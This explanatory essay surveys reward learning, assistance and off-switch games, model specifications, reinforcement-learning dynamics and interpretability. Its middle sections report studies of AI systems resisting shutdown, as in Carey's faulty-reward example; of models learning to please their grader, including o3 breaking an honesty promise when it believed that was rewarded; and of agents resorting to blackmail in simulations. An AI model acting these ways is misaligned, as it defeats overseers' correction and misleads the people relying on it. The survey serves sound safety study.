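In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most *reward*, a number that programmers assign to what happens. Choosing the reward is difficult. A cleaning robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up, for example, does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer from a person's behaviour the reward function they are maximizing. The forward map here takes a reward function to the behaviour that earns the most reward.

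Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all, because every action is then equally good. A less obvious family comes from a formula known as potential shaping:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

s is the situation before a step, and s′ is the situation after it. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Φ can assign any number to each situation, as long as it assigns zero to final ones.

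Suppose someone walks from home to the office through either a café or a park. The café is worth 2 to them, the park 0 and reaching the office 10, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be −10 at the café, 10 in the park, and 0 at home and at the office.

| Route | Rewards under R | Total | Rewards under R′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 2, then 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | −7, then 20 | −7 + 0.9 × 20 = 11 |
| Park | 0, then 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9, then 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

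The totals match because each step subtracts the Φ that the previous step added. A machine that uses R′ to choose a route will therefore choose the café, as the walker does. It will also choose correctly if the streets change, since the cancellation does not depend on the map. But anyone who reads R′ as a list of likes and dislikes will wrongly conclude that the walker hates the café.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with various kinds of evidence, even when data is unlimited. They call this ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result. By this standard, most kinds of evidence are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment they came from.

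A reward learned from behaviour in one environment can lead to the wrong choice in another. Suppose a driver who takes the motorway arrives early half the time and late half the time. Arriving early is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 2, which averages 6, so the driver prefers the motorway to side streets that are always worth 5. A learned reward of 0 for arriving early, 12 for arriving late and 5 for the side streets predicts the same choice, because the motorway still averages 6. In a city where the motorway always gets the driver there early, the motorway is worth 10 under the true reward but 0 under the learned one, while the side streets are worth 5 under both. The learned reward therefore predicts the wrong choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds differ between two environments, behaviour in the first does not limit which behaviour the learned reward will favour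 in the second. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome of a step, as they do for the driver.

Asking the driver to compare early and late arrivals would settle this case. In theory, enough such comparisons determine the reward for every possible step, provided that people's mistakes follow a particular pattern. The model assumes that people choose the better option more often when the difference in value is larger, with 73% of the time corresponding to a difference of one unit and 88% to two. In this model mistakes add information, because people who never made them would reveal only the order of their preferences.

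### Telling goals from mistakes

Skalse and colleagues caution that real people are rarely optimal, and rarely make mistakes exactly as such a model assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that has to infer a person's goals and mistakes together. They call the rule that turns a person's reward R into behaviour the *planner*, p, so the behaviour is p(R). The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. Both p and R are unknown, and for any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from R.

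In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker, has a full house, and must decide whether to call or fold. Only an unlikely hand could beat hers, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that his cards are better. Either explanation fits her call, even though the two goals are exact opposites.

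Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, does not help infer a person's reward from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts from blind habit. Another is that the person's only goal at each moment is to do exactly what they do. A program for either explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The correct explanation must also contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter.

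Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a person's actions can be explained as maximizing R, they can also be explained as minimizing −R. Both explanations predict the same actions, and they are about the same length when written as programs. A machine that wrongly picked the second would take −R as the person's goal and maximize it on their behalf, and so work against them in everything.

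Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must record which habits are biases and how strong each one is. Critics reply that a very long account could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people's behaviour really does come from pursuing goals. They add that the same argument would count against physics, since a theory whose laws do nothing and whose starting conditions list every event in history also fits all the evidence, and few physicists worry about it. This is a good reply to the account based on blind habit, but it is much weaker against the one with a reversed goal, because "maximize" and "minimize" take about equally long to write. People also may not have a single reward function in their heads for any method to find.

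Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. A machine could start from some of the same assumptions. Experimenters can also give people tasks with known payoffs and measure their mistakes. This is the closest thing the field has to a phantom, the object of known structure used to test a medical scanner, although people may make different mistakes outside the laboratory.

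Looking inside the decision-maker may also help. If Alice's reasoning starts from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if it starts from Bob's manner, she probably wants to lose. But this requires knowing what the parts of her reasoning represent, which can be ambiguous too, as it is for researchers who study neural networks.

### Helping without knowing the goal

A helper can often do a good job without finding out exactly what someone wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a design problem now called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. The task is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward on average.

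In the notation for synthesis, S is the robot's way of acting and E is the person, the world and the prior. The specification φ is the requirement that the person do as well as possible. It doesn't require the robot to discover θ, and the robot doesn't adopt the person's desires. If the robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee without wanting any itself.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. A robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below one third. The average value of θ is then one sixth,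 so 90 staples are worth 75 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50. The robot therefore makes 90 staples without learning the exact value of θ.

The person can also do better by teaching. If θ is 0.49 and nobody is watching, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the person should make staples. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make a mixed batch worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 on the first pair and gains 4.1 on the robot's batch. A sensible teacher therefore violates inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

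*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on learning by watching. Suppose a guest is equally likely to drink only tea or to like tea and coffee equally. Seeing the guest take tea raises the probability of "only tea" to just two thirds, because a guest who likes both takes tea half the time. If the guest mentions disliking coffee, the observer knows they drink only tea.

An assistance game still needs a model of how people's actions depend on their goals, so the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found still applies. A robot that assigned equal probability to a goal and its exact opposite would value every action at zero and have no reason to do anything. The advantage is that the robot only has to distinguish between goals that call for different help.

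Finding good behaviour in these games is also computationally hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used small worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and scales assistance games to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game that, in the long run, achieve at least about 63% of the best joint strategy's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

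### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot in an assistance game can have a reason to leave the switch enabled. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

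Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from a book by Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. His options are worth the following:

- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Booking without asking is worth 10, the average of the range.
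- Asking is worth 18. Alice says yes with probability 60%, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and otherwise nothing happens.

Asking beats booking by 8 because it avoids the bookings that Alice would regret, which have a probability of 40% and would leave her worse off by 20 on average. If asking itself causes no loss and Alice always answers correctly, it is never worse than acting alone, and it is strictly better whenever Rob thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

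This incentive shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If he thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Alice might misjudge the hotel or Rob might mishear her, and even a small chance of such an error can outweigh the 0.5 gained by asking. Rob should stop asking if more than about 1.2% of answers are wrong, compared with about 31% in the first example.

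Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a robot should not always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against simply making a robot very unsure of what people want, because it would then be of little use. In their simulations, this uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

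### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

All these calculations use Rob's own beliefs. Suppose his programmers mistakenly give him a prior in which the hotel's value lies between 10 and 60. Booking and asking are then both worth 35 to him, so he will book without asking if asking has any drawback, such as a chance of a wrong answer. If Alice says no, he can only conclude that she made a mistake, because his prior rules out her disliking the hotel.

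Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* using an example with a bug in the reward function. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error has turned this into 2 + 52θ. Under the faulty reward function, the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so the system takes it whatever the person says. This gives a 5% chance of losing 50, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the person can ever gain. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty system calculates that it should ignore the instruction to shut down.

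Carey then considers a system whose code forces it to stop when told. The person can now earn 0.9 on average, but only if the system cannot avoid the button. Programmers could compensate the system for the reward it loses by stopping, but in one version of this idea it still avoids the button for even a slight benefit. More broadly, Carey argues that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. A switch that works only if the prior and the reward function are right gives little protection then.

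One reply is to give the robot a prior broad enough that it never rules out the truth. This would help, but Carey points out that no computer can reason about every possible world and goal, so programmers will have to take shortcuts, which may contain errors.

A better reply is to make shutdown part of the specification. Carey suggests adding a small, separately verified module that obeys shutdown commands and giving the system an incentive to keep it, and thinks an assistance game could probably include both. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown in an assistance game by adding a shutdown command to the person's message. It requires that the robot neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and that preferences about shutdown be independent of all other preferences. A mistaken belief about hotels would then give the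 robot no reason to ignore the command, though it would still have to be right about the command itself.

Neth doubts that a robot would always want to learn what people prefer, even if it had a reasonable prior. Designers may want robots that give extra weight to the worst case, and such robots sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information that might mislead them. A robot may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

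Sometimes the person is better off if the machine doesn't ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
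|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on the new system, and this strategy earns an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. In such games, giving the user more information can even lead the assistant to ask less often. A designer who wants a dependable off switch may therefore have to accept a less useful assistant to guard against errors that the model leaves out.

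### Working back to a design

People also run forward maps backward to find a design that will produce an effect they want. This is *inverse design*, a form of synthesis. One example is radiotherapy, a close counterpart of CT scanning. The doctor specifies the dose of radiation for each part of the body, and a computer works out the beams that will deliver it.

Suppose the slice with four squares has a tumour in the top left, and beams can only travel along rows and columns. A beam of strength 1 along the top row and another down the left column give the tumour a dose of 2, each of its two neighbours a dose of 1, and the far corner nothing. A dose of 2 for the tumour and nothing elsewhere is unrealizable, because every beam that hits the tumour also crosses a healthy square. If the doctor allows the neighbours up to 1.2, many plans work. For example, the doctor can send a beam of 0.8 through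 the more delicate neighbour and a beam of 1.2 through the other.

Having many solutions gives the doctor a choice, but it would prevent a CT scanner from producing a reliable picture. The instability in the two equations can also give a designer a choice. The pairs (1, 1) and (0, 2) produce almost the same readings, so a designer who needs those readings only to within 0.001 can use either pair or anything in between. Potential shaping similarly lets people who design reward functions add hints, such as points for getting closer to a goal, without changing which behaviour is best.

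The calculations for explaining a system and designing one can be almost identical. Seismologists often start with a rough model of the rock, compute how each small change to it would affect the mismatch with the recorded echoes, and adjust the model to reduce the mismatch. Engineers design optical chips in the same way, but they reduce the mismatch with the light they want the chip to produce. In 2015 Alexander Piggott, Jelena Vučković and colleagues at Stanford used this method to make a device less than three thousandths of a millimetre across that sends two wavelengths of infrared light down different channels. Its pattern is irregular and unlike what an engineer would draw by hand. They could show that the device worked by measuring the light, without explaining what each part of the pattern does. Biochemists can test a newly designed protein in a similar way.

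Measuring the finished product matters because a computer search for the best predicted effect tends to pick designs whose effect the model overestimates. Similarly, a system trained to score highly on a reward function learned from people may find behaviour that the function overrates, but developers have no instrument that measures what people wanted.

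## Training as synthesis by search

Developers train neural networks through synthesis by search, much as the Stanford group's computer designed its optical device. In synthesis by design, engineers build a system from parts they understand, so they can explain how it works by the time they finish. In *Search versus design* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint argues that people need such an explanation before they can trust a complex system, and that search does not provide one.

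### Flint's argument

Flint describes design as a cycle of two activities. In *construction*, engineers put materials together and find out how they behave. In *factorization*, they reorganize the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. For example, while writing a small program, Flint needed code that repeatedly checks whether a job on an online service has finished and stops after a set time. Flint moved this code into a separate function, which a programmer can use knowing only what it does. Cars have such parts at every level, because many engineers had to share the work of designing them.

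By this account, search constructs a system without factorizing it. A computer changes the system slightly, scores it and repeats. The score depends only on how well the system does its task, and Flint argues that the vast majority of possible systems are tangled, just as most valid computer programs would be unreadable. Unless clarity also raises the score, search will almost always end at a tangled system.

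Flint's remaining premise is that testing may be enough to trust a simple object, but not a complex one. The US aviation regulator, for example, approves a new aircraft only after tests and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works. Flint concludes that search will produce powerful systems that nobody has good reason to trust, and that companies will be tempted to use them anyway. Search speeds up with more computing power, but design was still limited by the speed of human thought, so Flint wanted researchers to automate design as well.

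### A sorting network and a sorting program

Suppose someone needs a system that sorts lists of whole numbers, and a single mistake would kill people. They could train a neural network or write a program. Flint chose this example because it suits training unusually well. The specification is exact, and a computer can generate as many training examples as needed.

Suppose the trained network passes every test. There are 10²⁰ lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99, so trying them all at a billion tests per second would take more than 3,000 years. Any set of tests also leaves out lists longer than its longest and numbers larger than its largest. Flint would not rely on the network without working out what each piece does and checking whether the pieces add up to a correct method of sorting.

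A simple sorting program takes numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already placed. Each insertion keeps the placed numbers in order and loses none, so the final list is correct. This argument applies to lists of every length. The programmer needed most of it to write the program, so explaining why the program works took very little extra effort.

Flint admits that the comparison favours design, because people already know how to sort. In 2020 nobody could hand-write a program to distinguish cats from dogs, but a network could learn to do it.

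Flint's premise about trust has exceptions. Measurement was enough for the optical device because only a few inputs mattered, and a proof can be enough for a network when someone can write the specification exactly. A language model that advises millions of people meets neither condition, so the premise holds for the systems that matter most here.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that "design" covers so much of human thought that automating it would amount to building AI. Flint accepted that this might be true, but replied that automated design would only have to produce things that machine learning can already produce, which is an easier goal. "Find a program that performs well" might also have sounded like the whole problem of AI, but researchers made steady progress on it.

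Another objection is that most real products come from a mixture of design and search. Engineers design something, test it and try again. Flint agreed, and added that improving a product line or a chip-making process over many years does look like a search. But a designer learns something general from a failed test. A programmer who finds that an online service sometimes returns nothing will change both the code and their understanding of the service, whereas a training step changes only the network.

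A designer's account can also be wrong. In the same small project, Flint took an error message to mean that a password had failed, then found by experimenting that it meant the requested project did not exist. A designer's account is therefore a good starting point, but it still needs checking.

It seems that a computer could search for a system and a description of it together. Flint thought it couldn't, because a search would have no way to tell whether the description is true to how the system works. But the computer can alter parts of the system and score the description on how well it predicts the results. The difficulty is choosing enough alterations and keeping the description simple.

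Language models have since automated a good deal of design. They write programs as separate, documented functions, and some of these programs come with machine-checked proofs. The documentation and proofs explain the programs but not the models that wrote them, which are still produced by search.

### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a related argument in 2019. Companies often train a model that nobody understands and then a second one to explain its decisions. According to Flint's summary, Rudin argued that these explanations serve to persuade people and may not accurately describe how the first model works. In one medical study that Flint reviews, a simple decision tree used to approximate a neural network disagreed with it on 10 to 15% of cases and didn't help people understand those cases.

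Rudin would train a model that people can read from the start. One such model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge can read the whole model in a minute and object to its use of age and sex.

Rudin also argues that readable models can usually be as accurate as complicated ones. Suppose a complicated model gets 70% of 1,000 test cases right. Chance alone could easily move that figure by a point or two, so a model that scores 69% may be just as good. Many models will fall within this margin, and Rudin expects at least one of them to be simple. The drawback is that simple models are harder to find, but researchers only need to develop the algorithms for finding them once.

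The argument is convincing for decisions based on a short list of facts about a person. It is much weaker for language models, because a system that can write software in dozens of languages needs more knowledge than would fit in a list of rules short enough to read. As a compromise, Flint suggests building complex models in a way that lets a short manual describe them accurately, as a 3D printer's manual does.

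### From what people want to what a model learns

AI companies write specifications for their language models. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both documents contain firm rules, such as a ban on sexual content involving minors, and guidance on honesty, tone and many other matters.

To train a model toward such a document, developers first train a network to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it on examples of good answers. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each request, a *grader* scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model that compares the answers with a written principle, as in the Constitutional AI method that Anthropic published in 2022.

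Some of what people want can be lost when they write the specification, when the grader rewards outputs, and when the model learns from those rewards. A test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) illustrates this. A developer has set up an assistant that must reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three to choose from. The correct reply is one haiku, because the Model Spec ranks the developer's instruction above the user's.

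Suppose OpenAI trained a model on this case and the model wrote one haiku. It may have learned to put developers above users, but it may instead have learned to obey whichever instruction came first, to keep answers short, or to work out what a grader would approve. All four would earn full marks here, so the score doesn't show which one the model learned.

Even the written specification leaves many cases open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. In many of these cases, the specification's principles contradicted each other or were too coarse to separate a good answer from a better one.

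Anthropic deliberately leaves more to the model's judgement. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, by a writer at OpenAI, compares the constitution to a letter that tries to pass on some wisdom. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objects that if the model decides how to balance competing principles, Anthropic has not fully specified what the model should do. The objection is correct, but a longer list of rules would also leave some cases uncovered.

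Whoever scores the answers must fill these gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that vague or conflicting principles give annotators and training algorithms a lot of discretion over which answers to prefer. An AI grader can also misapply a clear rule. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be all their grader needs, but that the grader judged more accurately when they added a short note on what counts as compliance in each case.

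The model may then learn something other than what the grader rewarded. In a well-known experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. To find out how such unintended goals arise, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that conspicuous features of the training tasks strongly influenced these goals.

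### Why unrewarded traits spread

Training can also spread a habit that the grader never rewards, if the habit tends to occur in answers that score well. Suppose a model follows a user's hint in half of its answers. Those answers are right 75% of the time and the others 45% of the time, so 60% of all answers are right. The grader rewards only correctness. If one training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.85, the share of answers that follow the hint rises to

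0.5 × (0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.85) ≈ 51.9%.

The general rule is that the average level of a trait, T, changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more than the rest. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. It has a second term for traits whose measurement changes during training, but this is zero for anything that one can read off the answer itself.

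Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested the equation on a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints of varying accuracy, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely tracked this change. A larger model that can do the sums unaided would gain less from the hints, so the effect may not be as large.

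The outcome also depends on what the model did before reinforcement learning began, so the same reward can produce different models from different starting points. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), if a share π of answers shows a behaviour with reward advantage g, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to gπ(1 − π). The log-odds of a behaviour found in half of all answers therefore grow about 25 times as fast as those of an equally rewarded behaviour found in 1% of them. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread, however well it would score.

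*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. For example, if a model has 10,000 training steps spread over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind can gain from only about 100 steps, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can gain from all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes this habit dominant even if it starts very rare.

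This is awkward for developers because variety is also their usual remedy for narrow mistakes. Moving the coin around the level would train the video game agent to stop running to the right, but it would not discourage a model from working out which destination the grader rewards.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model that has learned to please its grader can look just like one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what the model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

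The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents had to cover both the grader and users because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

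Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
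|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise more often than the early one when it believed breaking it would be rewarded, and less often when it believed honesty would be. A developer who saw only the 9% might well have concluded that training had made the model more honest. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

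The results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, and they may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so it is unclear which features of training matter. But the finding for o3 is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such a model. Further training may not remove the tendency, because there is nothing to correct when the model guesses correctly what the grader rewards.

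### How closely models follow their specifications

Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how well their models follow their specifications. OpenAI has begun to do so. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o, from 2024, complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, in 87%.

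Some of the improvement over GPT-4o is because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained that model. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no attempt to trick the model, so the rates could be lower under pressure. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, and it may misread the document in the same places when it answers and when it grades.

*SpecEval* (2025) used a similar design to test models from three companies, with each company's model judging its own answers against that company's guidelines. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These scores are hard to compare because the guidelines differ, and a company can raise its score by writing less demanding guidelines.

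*BMMS* (2026) gets around this by testing models on each other's documents. GPT-4o violated 70.7% of the Model Spec's hard constraints at least once, while two Claude models violated 0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's constitution. Every model did better on the constitution, so part of the difference is that the Model Spec is harder to follow. But the Claude models broke the Model Spec's hard constraints about half as often as GPT-4o, even though Anthropic did not write it. A newer generation of models closed roughly half of that gap.

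Much of what any specification requires is ordinary decency and competence, which models can learn from other parts of their training, so a high score does not show that the specification caused the good behaviour. To measure its influence, developers would have to train two models identically except for the text of the specification.

### Whether a fixed specification can be enough

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that even a model that followed its specification closely would not stay aligned as it became more capable, if the specification never changed. The argument combines three ideas from philosophy:

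- Facts about what people do cannot settle what they ought to do. Someone who picks one answer over another may be acting on a deep conviction, on a whim or by mistake.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single ranking of outcomes can represent them all.
- A capable AI system changes the world in ways that alter what the words in its specification mean. An assistant trained to get users' consent, for example, may become so close to them that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused.

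Spizzirri grants that each problem has partial solutions but argues that these solutions undermine one another. Learning values from more data works only if the data reflect consistent values. Keeping several goals avoids a single ranking, but it works only if the goals keep their meaning. Spizzirri does not claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail, and accepts fixed specifications for limited tools under outside supervision. Spizzirri says the problems become a trap only when a specification stops being open to revision.

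The first idea is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because people who write a specification can decide what to require rather than derive it from facts. The idea does count against methods that infer values from behaviour alone, which have similar trouble telling goals from mistakes.

The point about values is correct, but it doesn't fully support Spizzirri's conclusion. A specification can rule out some outcomes and allow the rest without ranking them all, as the rule for the heated room allows any thresholds between 18 and 22 degrees. If people accept all the remaining options, an arbitrary choice among them does no harm, though Spizzirri objects that the system must still pick one and that an arbitrary pick gives up the claim to be aligned. The difficulty arises when every option sacrifices something people refuse to give up. The specification is then unrealizable, and somebody has to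 decide which requirement to relax.

A fixed rule can accommodate changing meanings by referring to things that change. A rule to follow the current law stays the same when the law changes, and an assistance game has fixed rules but lets the robot keep learning what the person wants. Spizzirri's examples are also not new enough to support the argument. Consent won through false friendship is an old problem, and someone writing the rules carefully could have excluded it from the start. Still, nobody writing rules will think of everything, which is a good reason to keep revising them.

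Companies already revise the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a living document, and in October 2025 it added guidance on users with delusions or mania and on respecting people's relationships with others. A model in use may not reflect a revision until its developers retrain it or give it new instructions.

Spizzirri's example shows a risk of revision. If developers updated the rules on consent according to what users approve of, an assistant that had won users' trust by manipulation would be shaping the rules meant to restrain it. Someone outside that relationship has to make the changes. Revision also can't fix a model that ignores existing rules. Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which leading models acting as office agents in simulations sometimes resorted to blackmail, although their developers already wanted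 to prevent it.

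## Interpretability as an analysis problem

Retraining a model that ignores its rules may stop the behaviour without removing the cause, so some researchers study what happens inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by finding the computations its internal parts carry out. Unlike biologists studying an organism, researchers can read and change every number in the network. But turning those numbers into an explanation is hard, and showing that the explanation is correct is harder still.

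### Circuits, mappings and two tests

A network consists of *neurons*, each of which combines the numbers it receives into one number, its *activation*. The network below has two neurons, P and Q, and two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1. Its answer is 1 if its output is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| x | y | P = max(0, x + y) | Q = max(0, x + y − 1) | Output = P − 2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
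| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, a rule known as XOR. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation of a network's behavior into two components. The *circuit* is a set of its neurons and connections that computes the output from the inputs. The *mapping* translates activations in the circuit into the steps of an algorithm that a person can follow. Here the circuit could consist of both neurons, P and Q. A natural mapping translates P as "at least one input is 1" when it is above 0.5, and Q as "both inputs are 1". The algorithm is then to output 1 when at least one input is 1, but not both.

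Researchers often judge a circuit by its *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's after everything outside the circuit is removed. The circuit with both neurons has an error of 0%. P alone outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so it differs from the full network on one input in four, an error of 25%.

P is exactly 1 when exactly one input is 1, so every row of the table also fits a second reading, in which P computes the whole answer and the output copies it. To test the mapping against this reading, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, in which they run the network on one input but give a neuron the activation it has on another. Suppose they run the network on (0, 0) but set P to 2, its value on (1, 1). If P means "at least one" and Q means "both", the answer should be 1. If P alone determines the answer, the answer should be 0, which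 is correct for (1, 1). The output is 2, so the network answers 1, which supports the mapping.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the mapping predicts the network's answer. The two inputs for a swap of P can be picked in 16 ways. The "at least one" reading predicts the answer correctly for all 16, while the reading that P holds the whole answer does so for 11, or 69%.

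### When many explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues asked whether these tests always leave only one explanation. They trained a small network on XOR, with two layers of three neurons, so that a computer could try every possible circuit. They then applied both strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. In this network, 85 different circuits had zero error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or", for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

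The other strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for a part of the network that carries it out. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, "the first input without the second, or the second without the first" gives the same answers as "at least one, but not both". Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

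One reason for such numbers is that networks have redundant parts. Suppose the small network above had a third neuron, R, that computes the same thing as P, and its output were P + R − 4Q. It would still compute XOR, even if someone deleted P or R. Three circuits therefore have zero error: P with Q, R with Q, and all three neurons together. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out only the last. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity could not single out one explanation.

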